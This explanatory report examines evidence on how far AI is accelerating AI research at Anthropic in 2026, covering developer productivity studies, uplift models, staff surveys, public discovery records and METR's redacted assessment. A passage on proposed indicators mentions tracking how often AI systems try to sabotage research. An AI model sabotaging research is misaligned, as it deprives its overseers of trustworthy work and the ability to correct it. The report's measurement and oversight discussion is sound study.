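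Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more.

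Two stricter methods gave estimates of only 1.14 and 1.18 times, with weak statistical support. These may be too low, because if a better model helps everyone in the same month, its effect can look like a general trend in such comparisons.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase in pull requests did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But the number each reviewer handled doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits METR's finding of a slowdown in large, mature projects. The company let its developers use AI tools without limit, so He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, though an AI laboratory with stronger models might exceed it.

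Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect from typing code to releasing software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before and after they adopted AI tools. MIT Sloan and the trade publication LeadDev report further figures from the same study, which give the following multiples for the newest tools:

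| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.65 times |
| Projects | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times (1.2 according to LeadDev) |

The increase in lines of code is almost the same as Anthropic's, but releases rose by less than a third. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so neither can easily replace the other. If the two had equal weights, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. They also found moderately more new apps in four marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

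These multiples can't be applied directly to AI research, because a researcher may run a piece of code once, learn something from it and never release it. But the table shows that an eightfold increase in lines of code can come with a much smaller increase in finished work.

METR's first trial also shows how lines of code can overstate productivity. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines on tasks forecast to take the same time. They took 19% longer, but measured by lines per hour they would have appeared about a quarter faster. Counting only merged code, as Anthropic does, excludes some useless work. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one benchmark. Merged code can still be longer than necessary or do something of little use.

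### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa's note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, tries to work out how much more research the extra code represents. It assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the simplest model

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $U$ is the uplift, $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time once spent coding. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

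That model fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, $\sigma$, at 1. Other values turn out to make little difference. The following versions of a 40-hour week all produce eight times the code that a researcher once wrote in 20 hours:

| $\sigma$ | Code per hour, compared with before | Hours on code | Hours on other work | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 7 | 33 | 2.75 |
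| 1 | 8 times | 20 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 33 | 7 | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers gain less from each extra line. But they would then spend less time coding, so they could only have reached eight times the output if AI made coding extremely fast. That leaves them many more hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the week on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. Near $\sigma = 1$, the uplift changes with $\sigma$ in proportion to

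$$-\ln M + \frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}$$

which is zero when $M$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. The uplift would be 1.9 if $\beta$ were 0.3 and 4.3 if it were 0.7. Kwa is quite uncertain about this share and uses 0.5 because most people he asked found it reasonable.

Kwa roughly estimates from METR's first trial that AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same function, with a range from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing by the central estimate would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to 4.4 times. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 times.

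Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper on the trial, is more sceptical. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase in code would then be about 2.7 times, and the uplift about 1.6.

Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent rise. In late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level, and it has more than tripled since. His model also leaves out AI's help with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone.

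This seems a reasonable estimate for mid-2026, but the evidence for it is weaker than the close agreement in the table suggests. Kwa rejects values of $\sigma$ below 0.5 because they would imply that researchers write code more than 23 times as fast as before. If the real increase in code was nearer to 2.7 times, that argument fails, and values as low as Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 become possible. The two elasticities measure different things, but both depend on how much the human part of the work limits the rest.

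### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has also asked its employees directly. Their estimates rose nearly fivefold in eight months:

| When (2026) | Model | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | 2.5 times on average |
| March | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 employees on research teams | 4 times (median) |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Employees using the model | About 6 times |
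| October | The most capable internal model | Employees using the model | About 12 times on average |

The figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. The Indian Express reports that it is double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The rise may partly reflect who answered, since the people who use the newest internal model may be those who gain most from it. METR gave little weight to either the February survey or the October polls.

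Nobody knows whether people misjudge a large uplift by the same factor as a small one. If they do, the trend in staff estimates is informative even though the levels are wrong, and dividing 12 by the error of 1.5 in METR's first trial gives 8. The error may differ because a programmer can compare a two-hour task with similar tasks done by hand, while a researcher who has worked with agents for a year has little recent experience of working without them.

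### What "12 times" could mean

Even a careful, honest estimate of how much AI speeds up a researcher depends on which tasks it covers. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else. With AI, the same coding takes 2 hours, so the same week's work takes 22 hours instead of 40. That is a speedup of about 1.8 times on tasks the researcher would have done without AI.

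The researcher spends the other 18 hours using AI to build dashboards, tools and side analyses that would have taken 440 hours by hand. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 480 hours, or 12 times as long. But the researcher would never have built most of those extras by hand. If the extras are worth as much to the project as 40 hours of the old work, the value of the week has only doubled. The researcher could therefore truthfully report a speedup of 1.8, 2 or 12 times.

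In March, Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on even without AI, to try to exclude the extra ones. METR (2026) suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they actually did with AI, which inflates their answers.

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Respondents also recalled creating 1.3 times as much value with AI in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown.

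Seven people in that survey answered 10 or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the results of the earlier trial. The survey has weaknesses, including a response rate of about 2% among people METR emailed.

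A third meaning is the serial acceleration that Redwood Research describes, in which AI would be as useful as having every technical employee do 12 hours of work in each hour. This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI saves researchers time on their own tasks, because it also covers choosing experiments, interpreting results and agreeing with colleagues on what to do next.

### The range, and how to narrow it

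In the discussion *Suppose uplift at the start of 2026 was 1.6x*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was as useful to leading companies in early 2026 as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. This was one of the lower estimates for that period. By the middle of the year, estimates based on Anthropic's code ranged from about 1.6 to 3.2.

For October, 2 seems a safe lower limit, since the models had improved and staff reported twice the uplift of a few months before. The upper limit depends on how much to discount the 12. METR's respondents estimated their gain in value at about half to two-thirds of their gain in speed, and the same discount would reduce 12 to roughly 6 to 8. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

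Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of AI research. Redwood Research estimates that doubling the pace of capabilities progress would take a higher uplift, about 5.3. An uplift range of 2 to 8 is therefore compatible with either a doubling or a much smaller speedup.

METR is considering other trial designs, including short, intensive experiments with higher pay and trials that assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout. A more practical design inside a laboratory would give each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. The other teams would keep using the previous model, so nobody would have to work without AI. All teams would set their research questions before the draw, and reviewers who did not know which model each team had used would judge the results.

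Each such trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next, and these gains multiply. If each of four successive models made researchers 1.3 times as productive as the one before, together they would make them about 2.9 times as productive. The teams would still share code and ideas, so researchers using the older model would get some of the newer one's benefit, and the measured gain would be too small. The company would also have to keep its best model from some of its researchers for a few weeks, which may be the main obstacle when it is racing its competitors.

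## How could one tell that AI caused a speed-up?

A steeper rise in benchmark scores shows that a company's models are improving faster, but it doesn't show why. A bigger training run, a new method or a burst of hiring could produce the same rise. Each cause should also leave other traces, most of them visible only inside the company. The public record for 2026 shows a sharp speed-up in the discovery of security flaws and a likely one in mathematics, but no clear speed-up in the discovery of better algorithms.

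### Other explanations for a steeper line

| Explanation | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| More training compute | At a fixed amount of training compute, new models improve no faster than before |
| More staff | Headcount rises first, and output per person stays flat |
| More experiment compute | Teams run more or larger experiments but learn no more from each |
| New data | Gains are largest in the subjects that the data cover, and fade after a generation or two |
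| A single new method | Models with the method pull away from models without it, and competitors speed up when they copy it |
| A slow start by the developer | The pace falls back once the developer catches up with the leader |
| Training aimed at benchmarks | Scores rise faster on familiar tests than on new or private ones |

These causes can act together, and AI can be behind some of them. For example, if AI agents wrote the new training problems, then AI caused the speed-up through new data.

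Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a speed-up. On Anthropic's own index, the model seemed to represent six months of progress in two, a factor of 3. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large training run. The model's price was about five times higher, which suggested that it was about five times as large. He doubted that AI's help to researchers was the cause, because he put the true uplift at about 1.6, enough to make progress only 1.2 times as fast. With the weights that Redwood Research uses, a factor of 3 would take an uplift of about 12.

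Anthropic ruled out AI as the cause by asking the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes it as calling the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic also admits that it could not support this claim publicly, because the details would reveal the method.

If the jump came only from a large training run, progress in later models should have returned to its earlier rate. thezvi accepts that the public models fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased ones in METR's assessment don't. Ord still thinks the jump explains part of the result. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord calculates that allowing for the jump lowers the speed-up factor from about 2 to about 1.4. By that calculation, a one-off jump accounts for more than half of the apparent speed-up, but the underlying pace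 has still risen.

Catching up can be just as misleading. Suppose the leading company gains 15 points in a year, and a rival that started 10 points behind catches up by December. The rival has gained 25 points and seems to be progressing 1.7 times as fast, but it may lose most of that advantage once it has nobody left to copy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did.

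### The acceleration of 2024

The pace of progress on Epoch's index already nearly doubled once, around April 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. At that time Claude wrote at most a few per cent of Anthropic's code, and a year later METR's first trial found that AI tools still slowed experienced programmers down.

The usual explanation for the speed-up is reasoning models and the *reinforcement learning* that produced them, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Reasoning models follow a steeper trend than ordinary ones, which is fairly consistent with a single new method causing the change. The timing is less consistent, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. But Epoch's method fits two connected lines to the data, so a sudden jump in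 September could show up as a bend several months earlier.

A single method can also keep progress fast for a year. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a model's training compute and the company increases it tenfold every six months. After a year, it uses about as much compute as everything else did at the start. Until then, the company can get large gains by scaling up the same method. After that, scaling it further becomes as expensive as scaling the whole training run. A fast pace that lasts for a year is therefore weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it seems.

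Timing is also not enough to show that AI caused a speed-up. Rodriguez points out that Anthropic's speed-up began in about October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours at a time. That supports the case that AI was the cause. But AI coding assistants were also spreading in 2024, and someone who relied on timing could have credited them with a speed-up that came from reinforcement learning.

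### What a feedback loop should look like

If AI is speeding up research, a laboratory should find compute multipliers faster than its growth in staff and chips can explain. Suppose a laboratory has twice the staff and three times the experiment compute it had before. If staff and compute are weighted equally, its research effort should be about 2.4 times as large. If its algorithms are improving three times as fast, that leaves a factor of about 1.2 that AI could account for. This remainder is 1.1 if staff has a weight of 0.3, and 1.3 if staff has a weight of 0.7. The remainder would be larger if good ideas had become scarcer. Only the developer has the records for this calculation, and the remainder also includes luck, better data and any errors in the other terms.

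A speed-up due to AI should also outlast any one-off gain. Rodriguez writes that METR considered a hiring spree, a large dataset and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started Anthropic's acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can also check whether a speed-up lasts, but they have to wait for several more models. Even a lasting speed-up might not be due to AI, since one lucky discovery can follow another, or a single method can keep producing gains for a year, as reinforcement learning may have done.

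Uplift should grow with each internal model. Anthropic's staff report that it does, but their estimates are unreliable, so records of finished work are a useful supplement. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one such record, the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Epoch studied 41 core contributors and used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days included more than 24 hours' worth of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody can do that much unaided in a day, but a contributor may work on a change for a week and merge it on one day, and the language models' estimates may be wrong.

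If AI caused the speed-up, the gains should be largest where researchers use AI most. A company could rank its teams by how much they rely on AI and check whether the heaviest users had sped up more. This would be stronger evidence than a company-wide trend, because a larger budget or a better final training run helps all the teams. But researchers may use AI most on work with quick, checkable results, and that work might have sped up anyway. A team with an exciting new project may also be the first to get extra AI agents.

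Finally, some of the improvements should be traceable to AI's own proposals. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the main kind of calculation in a language model. According to Google's May 2025 announcement, this made an important piece of code in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes these figures.

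Amdahl's law implies that the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is a compute multiplier of about 1.01, so Google would need roughly 110 such savings to make training three times as efficient. The discovery was real, but AI would have to make about two of that size every week to match the usual yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

METR also quotes OpenAI's account of a larger gain, in which GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a small model that guesses the next words for a larger model to check. The resulting improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient, so the same chips could run about 15% more AI researchers. But the quoted passage does not establish whether GPT-5.6 Sol also had the idea for the training run.

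Companies choose which examples of AI finding an improvement to announce, and a person might have found the same improvement a month later, so these examples can overstate AI's contribution. They can also understate it, because a researcher may get an idea from a conversation with Claude, test it by hand and never record where it came from.

### What public discoveries show

For METR's August 2026 study of discovery, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for the effects of AI in public records. They plotted every data series they could find and checked whether its slope had changed around January 2026, which they chose as a plausible time for AI's influence to appear. They counted all discoveries, not just those credited to AI, so their figures include cases where AI helped someone who didn't mention it. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably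 remain.

The clearest change was in computer security. These are METR's counts of disclosed flaws in four widely used products, with the yearly rates they imply:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far | Yearly rate, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

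National and open-source databases also show an acceleration. For cURL and OpenSSL, AI accounts for most of the extra flaws on record. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's records of 2026 flaws mention AI, so the case there depends mostly on timing. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds some support by reporting a sharp rise in serious flaws around the time Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview in late March. The number of flaws known to have been exploited has grown much more slowly. One database recorded 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones.

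In mathematics, an acceleration is likely but hard to measure. Authors posted 743 new combinatorics papers to the main online archive in July 2026, about twice as many as in January, though more papers need not mean more discoveries. Cunningham and Rush also checked five established lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems in 2026, one of them only in part. Mathematicians also seem to be solving the problems left by Paul Erdős faster, but the rate had already risen in 2024, and Cunningham and Rush have no good explanation for that.

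None of the seven series on algorithms shows a clear change of slope. Two concern AI training directly. In one, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and five recent improvements came from AI, but they make up a fairly small share of the total. In the other, competitors train an image classifier. An AI system holds the latest accepted record, which cut the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but human competitors have made improvements as large before. The other series track the compression of text, the chess program Stockfish, two measures of progress on a class of optimisation problems, and the theoretical speed limit for multiplying matrices.

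This is the most relevant result for AI research, and it counts somewhat against a large speed-up. But it is weaker evidence than seven flat lines suggest. One of the series on optimisation problems has only one data point a year and ends in 2025, so it could not have shown a change in 2026. The compression record has not been broken since October 2023. People have also spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to work on these problems. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding security flaws.

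Laboratories have good reasons to hide algorithmic improvements, but not to hide most flaws they find in other people's software. Outsiders may also get weaker help than Anthropic's own researchers, since the company limits what the public version of Claude Fable 5 will do for advanced AI research. METR considers it quite plausible that the laboratories are speeding up in private. Even so, Cunningham and Rush find the flat lines puzzling, because a paper from January reported that a simple model using very little computing power set new records on all five optimisation problems attempted.

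### Proposed indicators

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside companies. The essay *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from GovAI, proposes 14 indicators for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Several bear on the cause of a speed-up:

| Indicator | How it would help | How it could mislead |
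|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Shows whether methods are improving faster | Doesn't show who improved them |
| Share of compute spent on each research activity | Shows a shift from experiments to running AI agents | Agents may waste what they use |
| Chips as a share of research spending | Rises if AI replaces labour | Also rises if chips become more expensive |
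| Number and seniority of researchers | Tests whether hiring explains the pace | Says little about how people work |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | Shows which tasks people have stopped doing | Intrudes on privacy, and people may change their habits |

Most of the other indicators concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The essay recommends using the indicators together because none is reliable alone. For example, chip spending might rise for many reasons, but a simultaneous fall in headcount and faster improvement in methods would be hard to explain without AI.

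Companies are least willing to publish the most useful figures. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defends removing the causes of the speed-up from METR's public report, partly because they could give competitors a roadmap. He accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company's large lead.

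Other proposals aim to improve the evidence companies already publish. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR recommended fixing the weaknesses of the company's staff survey and reporting other evidence that could give earlier warning. Redwood Research wants companies to publish the exact question they ask and how long people spent on it, and to have named leaders give estimates using a precise definition of uplift. METR's *Featured Research* also points to a list of technical questions that developers could answer about the risks from their models.

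METR has tried using records of work with AI agents, instead of people's opinions, to estimate how much the agents raise productivity. One of its notes examines 5,305 Claude Code sessions by its technical staff to put an upper limit on the gain. Such records can give only an upper limit because people ask agents for things they would never have done by hand.

The price of renting chips is a more public indicator. If automated researchers become very productive, the chips that run them become more valuable. Todd notes that prices used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Rising demand from ordinary customers would also raise the price, so a rise is more useful as a reason to investigate than as evidence of a cause.

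### Withholding the newest models

The most informative test would be for a company to withhold its newest models from some of its research teams. Giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early would measure uplift, but compute multipliers take longer to find. For perhaps six months, half the teams could use the latest models while the others used models from a year earlier. Every team would get the same experiment compute, and a separate group would measure each improvement in a standard training run without knowing which team had found it. New data, hiring and larger training runs would affect both halves of the company, so they couldn't explain a difference between the two halves.

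The nearest published proposal, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, is to compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone on the same research tasks. This would be easier to organise, but set tasks leave out much of what makes research slow, including vague goals and the need to coordinate with other projects.

Chance would be a serious problem because a few discoveries provide much of the progress. Suppose the standard deviation of teams' results equals the average result of the teams with older models. With 20 teams in each half, the company could reliably detect a doubling, which would be about three standard errors. A 1.5-fold gain would be only 1.6 standard errors, and detecting it as reliably would take about 80 teams in each half.

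People may also refuse to take part, as some developers did in METR's second trial. Using last year's models would be less of a sacrifice than using none, but the restriction would last six months. Those six months would also give the other teams' discoveries more time to spread and narrow the gap.

A laboratory could more easily get some evidence from outages of its best model. But researchers would probably spend a short outage reading, planning or holding meetings, then return to their experiments, so it would show little about how they would work if the model were gone for months.

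## Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. It is less clear whether its pace of progress had already doubled by then. METR's best estimate is that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence readers would need to judge for themselves.

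### From February to early November

In February 2026, Anthropic had a lower threshold, the automation of entry-level research, and already found it hard to rule out that a model had reached it. That month's Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of the risk from all its models, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

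METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which matters in a survey of 16 people. Much of Anthropic's remaining evidence came from internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR noted in an updated review that outsiders could not see this evidence. METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked a possible large speed-up before full automation, which anticipated METR's findings that autumn.

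In April, Anthropic published a measurement of its pace in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It used the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the AECI's benchmarks are private to Anthropic, so a score on one index can't be compared with a score on the other. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores and tried joining them at different dates:

| Where the lines join | Points a year before | Points a year after | Factor |
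|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Release of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The second result comes from only two months of data, and even the first depends heavily on Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. Anthropic estimated from its staff's reported uplift that AI had sped up progress by a factor of less than 2.

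*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions of the next Risk Report, from August. In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was also just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

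METR calculated that a leading indicator in the private version pointed to a factor of 1.97, and thought that describing the result as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as below 2. The public statement was accurate, but METR's criticism is fair because no measure of AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than it gave METR. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

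In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an "early warning threshold". This phrase most likely refers to the policy's threshold for AI research, since the report had to address that threshold. The name fits because a company can double its pace well before AI systems could take over directing the research from people. On that reading, the models could plausibly have crossed the threshold while the catastrophic risk was still low.

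Two system cards in the autumn gave further estimates. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. A speed-up of 1.5 times or more could still be 2, so these figures don't show that Anthropic had slowed down since August.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it amended its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company's business and risks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, mentions new text on AI safety in the amended filing. Zinner reports that Anthropic now warned it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Such a warning is weak evidence by itself, because companies have legal reasons to tell investors about risks that may never happen. But this warning went further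 than anything Anthropic had told the public in August.

### What METR did at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, includes a German translation of the assessment's summary. Anthropic provided figures on its main training runs, reinforcement learning and training compute. It also provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with its staff.

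This was more access than METR had expected, but The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it model access and free usage.

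The unreleased models included three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. To put them on the same timeline as released models, METR could use the day each became available to most of Anthropic's employees. The newest models strongly affect the slope of a line that covers only a year, and without them the evidence for a lasting change would be much weaker.

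METR initially thought a clear acceleration of Anthropic's overall progress would be surprising, because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out and because progress depends partly on training compute. If training compute was not growing faster than before, something else would have to grow remarkably fast for progress to accelerate.

### What METR found

METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the AECI at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is almost the same as Anthropic's first estimate in April, but it is better supported. In April, a single outstanding model could have explained the result. By November, there were several newer models to test it against.

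The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the test tasks' difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Suppose a new model solves 73% of a set of hard tasks, up from 50% for the previous model. That rise takes only a small gain in ability if the tasks are all of similar difficulty, but a larger gain if their difficulty varies widely. Because only the newest models do well on the hardest tasks, the assumption changes the recent slope more than the old one.

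METR also considered evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its subjective estimate of AI's share was about 80%. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

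The interviews suggest that AI was helping researchers test more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another, whom Rodriguez quotes, described teams that "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". More attempts should lead to more discoveries, but the gain depends on how good the extra ideas are. If researchers used to test their best three ideas and now test ten, the other seven are probably worse, so the number of discoveries may grow much less than threefold.

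Nearly all of this help came from AI assisting people. METR's interviewees said that fully autonomous AI work was not yet making much difference, although there were signs that it soon would. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

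### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

METR gave three reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. It might have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may improve faster at these than at other tasks. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

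It also gave three reasons why the estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, so an average over the whole year could understate the current pace. Further automation could speed up research again. And the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not started rising much faster even though AI is now helping to solve famous open problems.

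The strongest objection to the 1.9 comes from Ord, who attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from Mythos's larger training run and puts the underlying factor at about 1.4. At the old rate of 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.9 gives about 29 points in a year and a factor of 1.4 gives about 22, so the jump would have to account for roughly 7 or 8 points. In Anthropic's April chart, Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points more than Opus 4.6, which was two months older. The old trend would have supplied nearly 3 of those points, which leaves about 5 for the jump. That is enough to explain much of the difference between 1.9 and 1.4, but probably not all of it.

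Mythos can't be the whole explanation, because the unreleased models continue the steeper trend, but Ord's figure of 1.4 already allows for some lasting acceleration. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but his reply can persuade only people who already trust METR's judgement.

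METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a factor of around 2. This is hard to reconcile with the range of 1.1 to 2.9 unless the results depend much more on the assumption about task difficulty than on the other choices. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. His check is useful because it did not depend on Anthropic's cooperation, but public data can't confirm scores for models that only Anthropic has used.

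Several specialists also changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and now says he was seriously wrong. The assessment persuaded people who had thought hard about the question and expected a different answer. But they were mostly reacting to the same report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

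### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for thinking that AI was now the main cause of the acceleration. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The public version has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide.

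The missing evidence might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Outside experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material. METR said the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. In his statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote that this would make "the risks METR is worried about worse", and he also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible for a training method or a plan for a future model. If Anthropic has found a cheap way to double its pace, publishing it could speed up the whole industry.

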